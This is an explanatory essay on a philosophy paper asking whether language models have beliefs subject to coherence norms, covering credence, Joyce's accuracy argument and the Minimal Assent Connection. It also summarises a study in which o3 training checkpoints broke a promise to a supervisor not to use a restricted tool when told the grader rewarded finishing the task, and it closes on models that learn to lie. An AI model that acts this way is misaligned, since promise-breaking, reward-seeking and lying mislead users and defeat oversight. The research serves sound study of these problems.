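# "Are Language Models Rational?": Hofweber and Colleagues on Belief, Coherence and Belief Revision in Language Models

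## The paper's question and the terms it uses

*Are language models rational?* (2024), by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and the computer scientists Peter Hase, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal, examines whether norms of rationality apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A norm of rationality is a requirement on how someone thinks. For example, a person ought not to believe both that Paris is in France and that it is not. The four authors argue that such norms apply to some language models but not others, depending on how they were trained.

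All four listed the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill as their address when they posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in June 2024. They last revised it in November 2025. Its subtitle, *The case of coherence norms and belief revision*, narrows the question. The authors consider only belief, among the states that might be rational or irrational, and focus mainly on coherence norms, which concern how beliefs fit together. Their argument is philosophical. They report their experiments in a companion paper on model editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact.

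### Why belief matters for safety

People explain and predict one another's behaviour through beliefs and desires. A woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some in the pot. If she learns that the pot is empty, she will probably stay where she is. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether we can explain and predict an AI system's behaviour in the same way. We can if its behaviour comes from internal states that represent the world and are subject to norms of rationality. If the system only shuffles symbols that mean nothing to it, or multiplies matrices that represent nothing, we will need another way to predict what it does. The authors expect the answer to affect work on safety, on explaining what models do, and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

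Such predictions depend largely on coherence. Suppose an engineer establishes that a model believes a certain server is offline. If the model's beliefs are coherent, she can infer that it does not also believe the server is answering requests, and she can expect the belief to show in its answers whenever the server's status comes up. Otherwise, she has to check everything else separately.

Even if this argument succeeds, it makes only half of a case for safety, because predicting behaviour requires knowing desires as well as beliefs. The woman in the example also has to want coffee. Hofweber and colleagues accept that desires and intentions can be assessed for rationality too, but they leave them for later as harder cases.

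### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence* (2024) contains a compact description: a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, each one an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. After the words "To be or not to", for example, a good model puts most of the probability on "be". In symbols:

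P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) = x

The model assigns probability x to tₙ as the next token after t₁ to tₙ₋₁. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that its probabilities move closer to how the text continues. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. Suppose most sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model that gave "Sydney" a high probability would be doing what its developers optimised it to do, but it would be wrong about Australia. Much of the paper's argument depends on this difference between predicting text well and being right about the world.

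Most people never use a model in that condition. Developers usually fine-tune it first, which means training it further. They may use more text of a special kind, such as questions with answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people rating the model's outputs. The developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs. They then adjust the first model's weights so that its outputs get higher scores. Raters can reward an answer for being helpful, concise or elegant, but the reward that matters to Hofweber and colleagues is the one for being truthful.

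After RLHF, the model is still a function from tokens to probabilities, but the standard for good probabilities has changed. Before RLHF, "Sydney" scored well as the capital of Australia because it matched the training text. Once raters mark down false answers, the probability of "Canberra" should rise, however rarely it appeared in that text.

"Are Language Models Rational?" notes that usage of "pre-trained" and "fine-tuned" varies in the field. It calls a model pre-trained if it has been trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned if it has had further training after that. Fine-tuning alone is not enough for the paper's argument, because a model tuned only to be funny would be no more closely connected to the truth than before.

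### Two senses of "rational", and two ways to fall short

AI researchers often use "rational" just as a term of approval for a system that does what it is supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues call this the deflationary notion and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell for it. A chess program that wins its games is rational in this sense, however it finds its moves.

The representational notion, by contrast, concerns the internal states behind behaviour. When people call a decision rational, they usually mean that it followed properly from what the person believed and wanted. A driver might misread a sign, conclude that the bridge is closed, and take a side road that happens to be faster. She would arrive early, but her reasoning would still be poor. On the deflationary notion, whether language models are rational is a nearly trivial question, because any model that works well counts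 as rational. Hofweber and colleagues therefore ask whether models are rational in the representational sense, and the rest of this report uses "rational" in that sense.

Neither a toaster nor a person with contradictory beliefs is rational, but for different reasons. The toaster has no beliefs, so norms of rationality do not apply to it, and Hofweber and colleagues call it *arational*. The norms do apply to the person, and she is *irrational* because she violates them.

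This affects how to interpret almost any test of a language model. Suppose a chatbot affirms a claim in one answer and denies it in the next. The contradiction shows irrationality only if the norms apply to the chatbot. If they don't, the chatbot has produced contradictory output without being irrational. More tests of the same kind would not settle whether the norms apply, because the results would fit either answer.

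Social scientists who study other cultures have long had to decide when to call strange behaviour irrational and when to explain it in non-rational terms. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) proposes applying the pragmatic and pluralist approaches they developed to language models. Hofweber and colleagues want a firmer basis for deciding whether the norms of rationality apply to a model, namely a fact about what its internal states are supposed to do. This would be a better answer if they can establish such a fact, but it relies heavily on the idea that a model's states are supposed to do anything in particular.

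### Norms at one time and norms over time

A *synchronic* norm concerns the beliefs that someone holds at one time. One example is the norm against believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. A person who discovers this contradiction in her beliefs has to change something, but she can satisfy the norm by dropping either belief.

People do break this norm, though researchers have found this hard to demonstrate. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025) reports two pre-registered experiments, with 500 and 274 participants, which identified individuals who held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. The experimenters designed some sets of questions to bring the relevant knowledge to mind and others to keep it from coming to mind, following an earlier proposal that people keep their beliefs consistent when they can easily recall the relevant information. As the title suggests, someone may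 agree that whales are mammals and know that mammals have hair, yet deny that whales have any. Nobody concludes from this that the person is arational, and a few contradictions would not show that a language model is arational either.

A *diachronic* norm concerns how beliefs change over time. Suppose a man is confident that a shop is open, sees its shutters down and stays just as confident. His beliefs at any one moment may be free of contradiction, but he has failed to respond to what he saw. Diachronic norms also apply to reasoning, because it proceeds in steps, each of which ought to rest on earlier ones. There is a large literature on whether language models can reason. Hofweber and colleagues think this question is hard to address properly without first settling whether the norms apply to models at all, so they begin with synchronic coherence.

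### Belief, credence and coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* lists several ways to describe what a person believes at a given moment, including the set of propositions she believes and a credence function. The set records full belief, which is all or nothing, so she either believes that the train leaves at nine or does not. A credence function assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly she believes it. She might have credence 0.95 that the train leaves at nine and 0.6 that it will arrive on time.

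The same entry lists a further option, a set of beliefs together with the order in which the person would give them up if the evidence went against them. Hofweber and colleagues treat this order as part of credence, since they take a credence closer to 1 to mean a belief that is harder to dislodge. But equal credences can differ in how easily evidence changes them. Someone may have credence 0.5 in heads both for a coin she has tested a thousand times and for one she has never seen before. Ten heads in a row should barely change her credence for the tested coin but should change it a good deal for the new one.

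Hofweber and colleagues use an example about Paris to distinguish a credence from a belief about a chance, since the two are easy to confuse. A woman with 99% credence that Paris is in France is almost certain of something true, and her belief is about a city. A man who believes that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France has a false belief about a chance, because Paris is in France and that is already settled. People can also be more or less confident in their beliefs about chances. A gambler might be only 70% confident that a loaded die has a one-in-four chance of landing on six. Once a coin has landed under somebody's hand, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but 0.5 is still the sensible credence, even for people who know this.

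Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), however, argue in *Belief about Probability* that credences *are* beliefs about evidential probabilities, which measure how far the evidence supports a claim. On their view, the woman believes that her evidence makes it 99% probable that Paris is in France. This conflicts with the broader statement by Hofweber and colleagues that a credence is not a belief about probabilities at all. The contrast between credence and chance still holds, since the evidence about the hidden coin can support heads to degree 0.5 whatever the coin has done. If Buchanan and Dogramaci are right, a language model has credences only if it has beliefs about evidential probability, which is more than Hofweber and colleagues require.

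Each kind of belief has its own coherence norms. Logical coherence concerns full beliefs, and its simplest demand is that nobody believe both a claim and its negation. Probabilistic coherence, in the sense that matters here, concerns credences. The view called probabilism holds that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and where two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the credences in each. "It will rain" and "it will not rain" cannot both be true, and it is a logical truth that one of them is. So for any claim p and its negation ¬p,

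cr(p) + cr(¬p) = 1

where cr(p) is the credence in p. A person with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain violates this, since her credences add up to 1.5. So does a person with 0.3 in each, even though he may fully believe neither claim and so never contradicts himself.

Credences can also cohere when full beliefs do not. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, the right credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99, and these credences cohere. But if a credence of 0.99 were enough for full belief, a person would believe that each ticket will lose while also believing that one will win. Coherence of one kind therefore does not guarantee the other, and Hofweber and colleagues argue for each separately.

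A language model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, but that alone does not make the model probabilistically coherent, because these are probabilities of tokens after one particular prompt, and a credence applies to a whole proposition. "Are Language Models Rational?" proposes a rule for connecting the two, the Minimal Assent Connection (MAC), which derives a model's credence in a claim from the probability that it answers yes rather than no.

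Coherence is also a modest standard. A man who thinks the moon landings were staged may still have beliefs that are all consistent with one another. His mistake, if he has made one, is in how he responds to evidence, which other norms of rationality govern. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence norms derive from those other norms or are independent of them, and Hofweber and colleagues do not address that dispute.

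### The three questions

With these terms in hand, the authors divide their question into three:

1. Do language models have internal states, such as beliefs, to which norms of rationality could apply?
2. If so, do coherence norms in fact apply to those states?
3. If they apply, do the models meet them?

The third question applies only to a model that passes the first two. A model that fails either of those is arational, and one that passes both but fails the third is irrational.

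Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only ordinary pre-training generally has no beliefs, because truth is not the standard for its internal states, so it is arational. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness may well have beliefs, and if it does, logical and probabilistic coherence norms apply to it as they do to people. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model meets those norms, and the authors leave that question largely open.

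## Why aiming at truth is said to bring beliefs and coherence norms

A quick argument that language models have beliefs is that they seem to know things. A chatbot can name the capital of France and answer thousands of similar questions, and nearly all philosophers accept that anyone who knows something also believes it.

Hofweber and colleagues find this too simple, because people can learn from things that know nothing themselves. A reader can learn a word's meaning from a dictionary, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow that a deer has passed. A language model might likewise carry information without believing anything.

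Some critics hold that nothing inside a model represents the world. Hofweber and colleagues leave that dispute to others. They grant that models have internal states that do, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

### The argument about pre-trained models

Not every representation is a belief. A man who imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, although what he imagines is false. If he believes it, his belief is defective. It may make him more confident in the kitchen, but a belief is supposed to be true, and this one isn't. Hofweber and colleagues build their argument about pre-trained models on this difference:

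1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. The standard for a model's internal states comes from what training optimises the model to do.
3. Pre-training optimises a model only to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text.
4. So a pre-trained model's states are defective if they make its predictions of text worse, and not simply if they are false.
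5. So none of them are beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a model that has built a *world model*, an internal representation of the world and of the people who wrote the text. Suppose the training text contains far more detective novels than police records. A model that represents amateurs as solving most murders might predict that text very well. It would be doing what it was trained to do, even though its picture of crime would be false. They accept that an accurate world model will often predict text better, but then accuracy is only a means to prediction.

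### Three routes to belief

The argument allows that other kinds of model could aim at truth, and in practice the most important way this could happen is fine-tuning. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, and truth can become part of the standard for those states.

Perception offers another route. A camera could feed a model images that change its internal states, much as sight changes a person's beliefs. Images alone are not enough, because a model trained on comic-book pictures would have no perceptual link to the world.

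Developers could also pre-train a model on text they have selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues add that the selection has to be deliberate, because if the text merely happened to be true, the model's states would not acquire the function of being true.

This last condition has the odd consequence that whether a model can have beliefs may depend on why its training text was chosen. Suppose two laboratories train identical models on the same text, but one chose the text because it was true and the other picked it by chance. The models would have the same weights and give the same answers, yet only the first could have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues care about belief largely because it helps to predict behaviour, but this difference in belief would not help to predict how either model behaves.

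The fine-tuning route has independent support. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a similar proposal by Mollo and Millière, who argue that fine-tuning on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factually accurate output. On that proposal, whether a model represents the world depends on this history of selection, and having a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient.

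### Does the goal of training settle what a state is for?

The premise that training sets the standard is the one most open to doubt. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) respond to critics who argue that a model cannot be sensitive to truth because its goal is to predict words. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies to make money. A model may likewise need to track the truth to predict text.

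Hofweber and colleagues do not make that inference, but the investor's case is a problem for them too. Suppose she wrongly believes that a firm has struck oil, buys its shares, and makes a fortune when a rival acquires the firm for its patents. Her belief served her goal but was still defective as a belief, because it was false. So a state can have truth as its standard while serving some other goal.

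They could reply that the investor already has a mind whose beliefs aim at truth, and that this aim must have come from somewhere. In people, it presumably came from evolution. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that humans are partly products of a process that maximises genetic fitness, and that they track truth as a by-product. If the goal of that process set the standard for human beliefs, a false belief would not be defective if it led to more surviving children, as a father's overestimate of his children's talents might.

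The natural way to defend the claim that human beliefs aim at truth is to separate the final goal from the function of each part. Hearts evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but the function of a heart is to pump blood. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses theories that treat mental states in this way. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured this state because it helped toads catch flies, and on these theories that history is why it represents such objects. Similarly, the function of a belief could be to get things right, even though evolution favoured believers because they left more offspring.

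But this defence also helps pre-trained models. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a model to predict the next word can select for the ability to track the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers then used probes, small separate programs trained on the model's internal activity, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the model's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. If the function of that record is to represent the board accurately, its standard is very close to truth, even though nobody fine-tuned the model for truthfulness.

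Hofweber and colleagues therefore have a difficult choice. If the standard is the overall goal of a process, human beliefs fail it. If the standard is the job that a state does, some pre-trained models may meet it. They might reply that perception corrects people's beliefs throughout their lives, while a model trained on text alone gets no such correction. But people have eyes and ears because these helped their ancestors survive, so the same question arises about perception.

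### Truth or approval

Hofweber and colleagues concede that the fine-tuning route has a weakness, which is that human raters reward answers they believe to be true. If most raters think that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model will get more reward by agreeing. They reply that human perception raises a similar problem, since it may connect people only with how the world appears. They leave open exactly what it takes for truth to become the standard for a state.

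*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training with rewards can teach a model to pursue the reward itself. The process that scores a model's outputs is called a *grader*. A model that aims to satisfy its grader normally behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the grader rewards what they intend. The researchers, from the AI safety group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed.

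They took two copies of the same model and fine-tuned them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and a user or developer who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated a grader gap:

grader gap = (rate of style f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite)

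A large positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the other party. The researchers measured it on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the gap stayed comparatively flat.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

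This is good evidence that training with rewards can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks its grader wants. It is weaker evidence about the fine-tuning Hofweber and colleagues have in mind, because these versions of o3 had been trained for capabilities, not on people's ratings of how truthful answers were.

The result also suggests that truthful answers and belief are less directly linked than the paper's argument requires. A model that breaks a promise because of what it has learned about its grader seems to be acting on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them. So a model trained to win approval might give false answers and still need accurate internal states. By the paper's test, those states would not be beliefs, because their standard would be approval rather than truth. This is hard to accept, since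 people who flatter others still have beliefs.

### Accounts based on what a state does

Herrmann and Levinstein avoid these difficulties by ignoring the purpose of training. They propose four criteria for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state mostly matches the facts on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the model's states are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
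- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the states in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model draws on the state to work out what to write.

To illustrate what it means for a model to use an internal record, Hofweber and colleagues imagine researchers reversing a model's record that umbrellas keep people dry. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that record.

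They require all four conditions because a state can meet one of them without being a belief. In earlier work, they tested probes that had seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. When the test included negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is not enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

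A pre-trained model could in principle meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, so they disagree with Hofweber and colleagues about which models can have beliefs. They also give coherence a different role, following the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that nothing has beliefs unless its states largely fit together. Suppose a model fine-tuned for truthfulness affirms and denies claims almost at random. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, it could have beliefs and be deeply irrational, while on Herrmann and Levinstein's it would have few beliefs or none, and so would be closer to arational. The two views can agree about milder cases, since a model could be coherent enough to have beliefs but less coherent than it ought to be.

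Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but they hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, and they regard this as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of planning in models that write and debug software over many steps, but they leave the question open. If they are right about what belief requires, fine-tuning a model for truthfulness is not enough to give it beliefs.

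Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from considerations of rationality that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that this argument fails and that it overlooks arational, purely associative thinking, in which one idea calls up another without inference, as "salt" calls up "pepper". They suggest that if models think at all, they probably think only in this way. This could suit a pre-trained model as Hofweber and colleagues describe it, which would be arational but not necessarily mindless. But it conflicts with their view that fine-tuned models are subject to norms of rationality.

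### From truth to consistency

Even if a model has beliefs, it is not obvious that they ought to be consistent. Text on the internet is full of contradictions, and a model that learned it faithfully would reproduce them. Hofweber and colleagues say people differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it conflicts.

Their answer again relies on fine-tuning. If a model's beliefs aim at truth, inconsistent beliefs must fall short of that aim, because at least one of them is false and therefore defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the norm of consistency applies to any model fine-tuned for truthfulness, provided that it has beliefs and that those beliefs are connected in the right way to the text it produces.

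The preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson introduced in 1965, challenges this step. In it, a historian writes a book containing 300 claims, each of which she has checked and believes. In the preface, she says that the book surely contains some mistakes, and she believes that too. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if all 300 claims are true, the preface is false. Yet she seems reasonable. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

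She could make her beliefs consistent by giving up the one in the preface, but that belief is very probably true. She could give up all 300 claims, but she would lose about 297 truths to get rid of about three errors. Someone who wants true beliefs has good reason to stay inconsistent here. A chatbot that answers a million questions and also warns users that it makes mistakes is in the same position.

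The argument works better for a direct contradiction. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not has one true belief and one false one, and she can tell this without checking where Paris is. If avoiding an error matters at least as much as gaining a truth, she gains nothing by holding both. So aiming at truth supports a norm against believing both a claim and its negation, but not a demand that all of a model's beliefs be consistent together.

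### From accuracy to probability

Credences handle the historian's case as they handled the lottery, since 0.99 in each claim and 0.05 in all of them together break no axiom of probability. To show that credences ought to obey those axioms, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It starts from the idea that someone who aims at truth should have credences close to 1 in true claims and close to 0 in false ones. The Brier score measures how far credences fall short of this:

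BR(cr) = (tv(p₁) − cr(p₁))² + … + (tv(pₙ) − cr(pₙ))²

Here tv(p) is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model has credence 0.75 in p and 0.45 in not-p. These add up to 1.2 rather than 1, so they are incoherent. If p is true, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.45)² = 0.265. The table compares these credences with a coherent pair.

| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
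|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 whether or not p is true. The original credences add up to 0.2 more than 1, and subtracting half of that excess from each gives the coherent pair. On a graph with one credence on each axis, this moves to the nearest point on the line where the two add up to 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the improvement is therefore half the square of the excess in both cases.

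Joyce proved more generally that for any credences that break the probability axioms, some set of credences that obeys them is more accurate whichever propositions are true. For coherent credences, no alternative is more accurate in every case. For example, moving from credences of 0.65 in p and 0.35 in not-p to 0.75 and 0.25 improves accuracy if p is true but reduces it if p is false.

The theorem doesn't show that coherent credences are always more accurate than incoherent ones. A model with credence 0.1 in p and 0.9 in not-p is coherent, but if p is true it scores 1.62, far worse than the incoherent model in the table. The theorem also doesn't show that the incoherent model should adopt 0.65 and 0.35, since its evidence might support another coherent pair.

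The argument also depends on squaring the errors. If the score added up the distances from the truth without squaring them, both pairs in the table would score 0.70 if p is true and 1.30 if it is false, so incoherence would not worsen the score. The usual reason for squaring is that it encourages people to report their uncertainty honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that someone who earns money according to her Brier score can expect to do best by announcing her actual credence. If the score used unsquared distances, someone who is 65% sure could expect to do best by claiming certainty.

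This detail matters for language models because of what fine-tuning rewards. Suppose that raters give a model one point for each correct answer, and that it answers yes to p 75% of the time and yes to not-p 45% of the time. Under the Minimal Assent Connection, these would be its credences if it only ever answered yes or no. If p is true, its expected number of wrong answers across the two questions is 0.70, which equals the simple distance between its credences and the truth. Changing to 65% and 35% would not change that number. The model would score best by always giving the likelier answer to each question. Its credences would then be 1 and 0, which are coherent but far too confident for a claim that the evidence makes only 65% likely.

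Joyce's argument therefore requires training to aim at accurate credences, which is different from rewarding true answers. Developers could train for accurate credences by asking a model for probabilities and scoring them against the facts with the Brier score. If a model has learned only to give answers that raters mark as true, Hofweber and colleagues still need a reason to think that accuracy is the standard for its credences as well as its answers.

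## Measuring how strongly a model believes something, and the problem of lying

Joyce's argument applies only to something that has credences. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so Hofweber and colleagues propose a rule, the Minimal Assent Connection (MAC), for turning these probabilities into credences in whole propositions.

### From "yes" to a credence

The simplest rule would treat the probability of "yes" as the credence:

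cr(p) = P(Yes | Is it the case that p?)

Suppose an invented model responds to the question about some claim p with these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of assenting, such as "Indeed" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.19 |
| Other ways of dissenting, such as "Never" | 0.01 |
| Evasions, such as "I cannot comment on that" | 0.20 |

The simple rule gives 0.50. This is too low, because "Indeed" expresses agreement just as "Yes" does. Researchers could force the model to answer only yes or no, but Hofweber and colleagues want a rule that works on any model as it stands. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting:

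as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every assent sequence s

This gives 0.60, which is still too low. The 0.20 for evasions counts against p, although declining to answer is not a sign of disbelief. So they define ds(p) as the same sum over ways of dissenting, and compare assent with assent and dissent together:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

It is hard to list every way of agreeing, so they also offer a Yes-No approximation, which uses only the words "yes" and "no". In this example it gives 0.50 / 0.69, or about 0.72.

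A drawback of leaving out evasions is that a model that assents with probability 0.003, dissents with probability 0.001 and otherwise declines to answer still gets a credence of 0.75. Developers train chatbots to decline some questions, so on those subjects the credence may depend on tiny probabilities that nobody had reason to make accurate.

### Why the two credences can add up to 1.20

Now suppose researchers ask the same model whether not-p is true, and it assents with probability 0.36, dissents with 0.44 and evades with 0.20. Its credence in not-p is 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45. Its credences in p (0.75) and not-p (0.45) add up to 1.20. These are the incoherent credences from the accuracy table above.

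MAC allows this because the two credences come from different prompts, and a model's answers to one prompt need not match its answers to another. If the credence in not-p were instead defined as the share of dissent from p, which is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, the two credences would add up to 1 for every model, and no experiment could find an incoherent one.

Hofweber and colleagues therefore treat the equation as(¬p) = ds(p) as at most a norm of rationality, which a model can violate. The model in the example violates it, since as(¬p) is 0.36 and ds(p) is 0.20. Probabilism requires something slightly different, which is that the odds reverse. The model is three times as likely to assent to p as to dissent from it, so it should be three times as likely to dissent from not-p as to assent to it, however often it evades. A model can satisfy the norm without meeting this requirement. If it assented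 to not-p with probability 0.20, as the norm demands, but also dissented with probability 0.20 and evaded the rest of the time, its credence in not-p would be 0.50, and its credences in p and not-p would add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

### Which answers count

Hofweber and colleagues leave "I am quite sure that p" off the list of assent sequences, even though it is a way of agreeing. They think a speaker should claim to be sure only if her credence is high, and they want to test models against that norm. If claims to be sure helped determine the credence, a model would partly satisfy the norm by definition. They suggest reading the phrase as "p, and I am quite sure of it" and counting only the first half.

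But the model assigns a probability to the whole phrase, and a measure of its credence has to account for that probability. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.30, "no" 0.20 and "I am quite sure that it is" 0.50. Its credence is 0.60 if we leave the phrase out and 0.80 if we count it as plain assent. So leaving the phrase out makes a model look less confident when it tends to say that it is sure.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) build up the same formula in the same three steps, then reject it because of how it treats hedges. The formula counts "yes" and "no" because of what they mean, and leaves out irrelevant words like "triangle". But "probably" and "unlikely" also express attitudes to the claim, so ignoring them is arbitrary. Including them is hard too, because each hedge expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability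 of appearing. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

Longer answers can lead to double counting. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If "Yes" has probability 0.50 and "indeed" follows it 8% of the time, "Yes indeed" has probability 0.04. That 0.04 is already part of the 0.50, so adding the two phrases would give 0.54. With enough overlapping phrases, as(p) could exceed 1. Counting only complete answers fixes this, and also avoids misreading "No doubt about it" as dissent because it begins with "No".

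### Wording, settings and reasoning

Keeling and Street point out that a model can give different probabilities for questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed ..." MAC uses the wording "Is it the case that p?", but there is no reason to prefer it to the others. This affects tests of coherence, because a question about not-p has to be worded differently from a question about p. If the two probabilities add up to 1.20 instead of 1, the model might have conflicting beliefs, or it might handle the word "not" badly.

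The probabilities also depend on a setting called *temperature*, which users can change to make a model's output more or less predictable. The model first computes a score xₖ for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σ exp(xᵢ / T)

where T is the temperature. Halving T squares the odds between any two tokens. In the worked example, "yes" is about 2.6 times as likely as "no", which gives the Yes-No approximation of 0.72. At half the temperature it would be 0.87, and at double the temperature 0.62, although the model's weights would be the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, as the one value that is not arbitrary. MAC needs some such rule.

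Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of belief when a model reasons at length before answering. Immediately after the question, "yes" has almost no probability because the model is likely to begin its reasoning instead. Once the reasoning has concluded that p, "yes" has a probability close to 1, even if the evidence was finely balanced. Researchers can instead ask the question a hundred times and count how often the model ends with "yes". Keeling and Street think this method could work with suitable settings, but they know of no account of why the spread of answers should reflect strength of belief. For example, a model that found the evidence 75% in favour of p might conclude "yes" every time.

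### Whether the number is a credence

Keeling and Street defend three claims about attributing credences to models. The first is that researchers mean these attributions literally. When they call a model 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they mean that the model has that degree of confidence, not just that a word has a certain probability. They also want more than calibrated numbers, meaning that 80% of the claims a model rates at 80% are true. Some warn that a model could produce such numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, without reporting any confidence of its own.

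Their second claim is that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. A model that navigates a simulated place using typed commands, and then describes the layout, might have degrees of confidence about where things are. It might instead be relying on statistical patterns in language. Even if the model's internal activity carries information about which claims are true, it need not contain a degree of confidence for each claim.

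The third claim is that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to track them. This applies to token probabilities, repeated questioning and asking the model how confident it is. Suppose the model in the worked example writes that it is 99% sure of p. Hofweber and colleagues would say that its words don't match its credence of 0.75. A critic could equally say that MAC has the credence wrong. Deciding who is right requires further evidence of the model's credence.

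Defenders of MAC could reply that it defines a model's credence rather than estimating it, so there is no hidden credence for it to miss. Economists often treat credences this way, as constructs they derive from a person's choices. But Hofweber and colleagues set out to study rationality in the representational sense, in which internal states explain behaviour, and a number that merely summarises a model's answers can't explain why the model gives them.

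MAC also gives a number for every model, including pre-trained models, which according to the paper generally have no beliefs. If three-quarters of the relevant answers in the training text were "yes", such a model might get 0.75 without believing anything. Hofweber and colleagues say the ratio measures strength of belief on the assumption that the model has beliefs. MAC therefore cannot help to show that a model has them.

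### When a model can lie

The paper defines lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes. Suppose a model accurately records internally that a server is offline but has learned to tell its users that it is online. When asked whether the server is online, the model says yes with probability 0.95 and no with probability 0.05. MAC then assigns the model a credence of 0.95 that the server is online, so the lie looks like a sincere mistake.

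Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that MAC measures *revealed belief*, meaning belief as shown in the model's answers, and that it will not work for models that have learned to lie. They also doubt whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces. MAC's failure with lying models is a serious gap in an account meant to help with safety, because the models whose behaviour most needs predicting may be the ones that mislead people.

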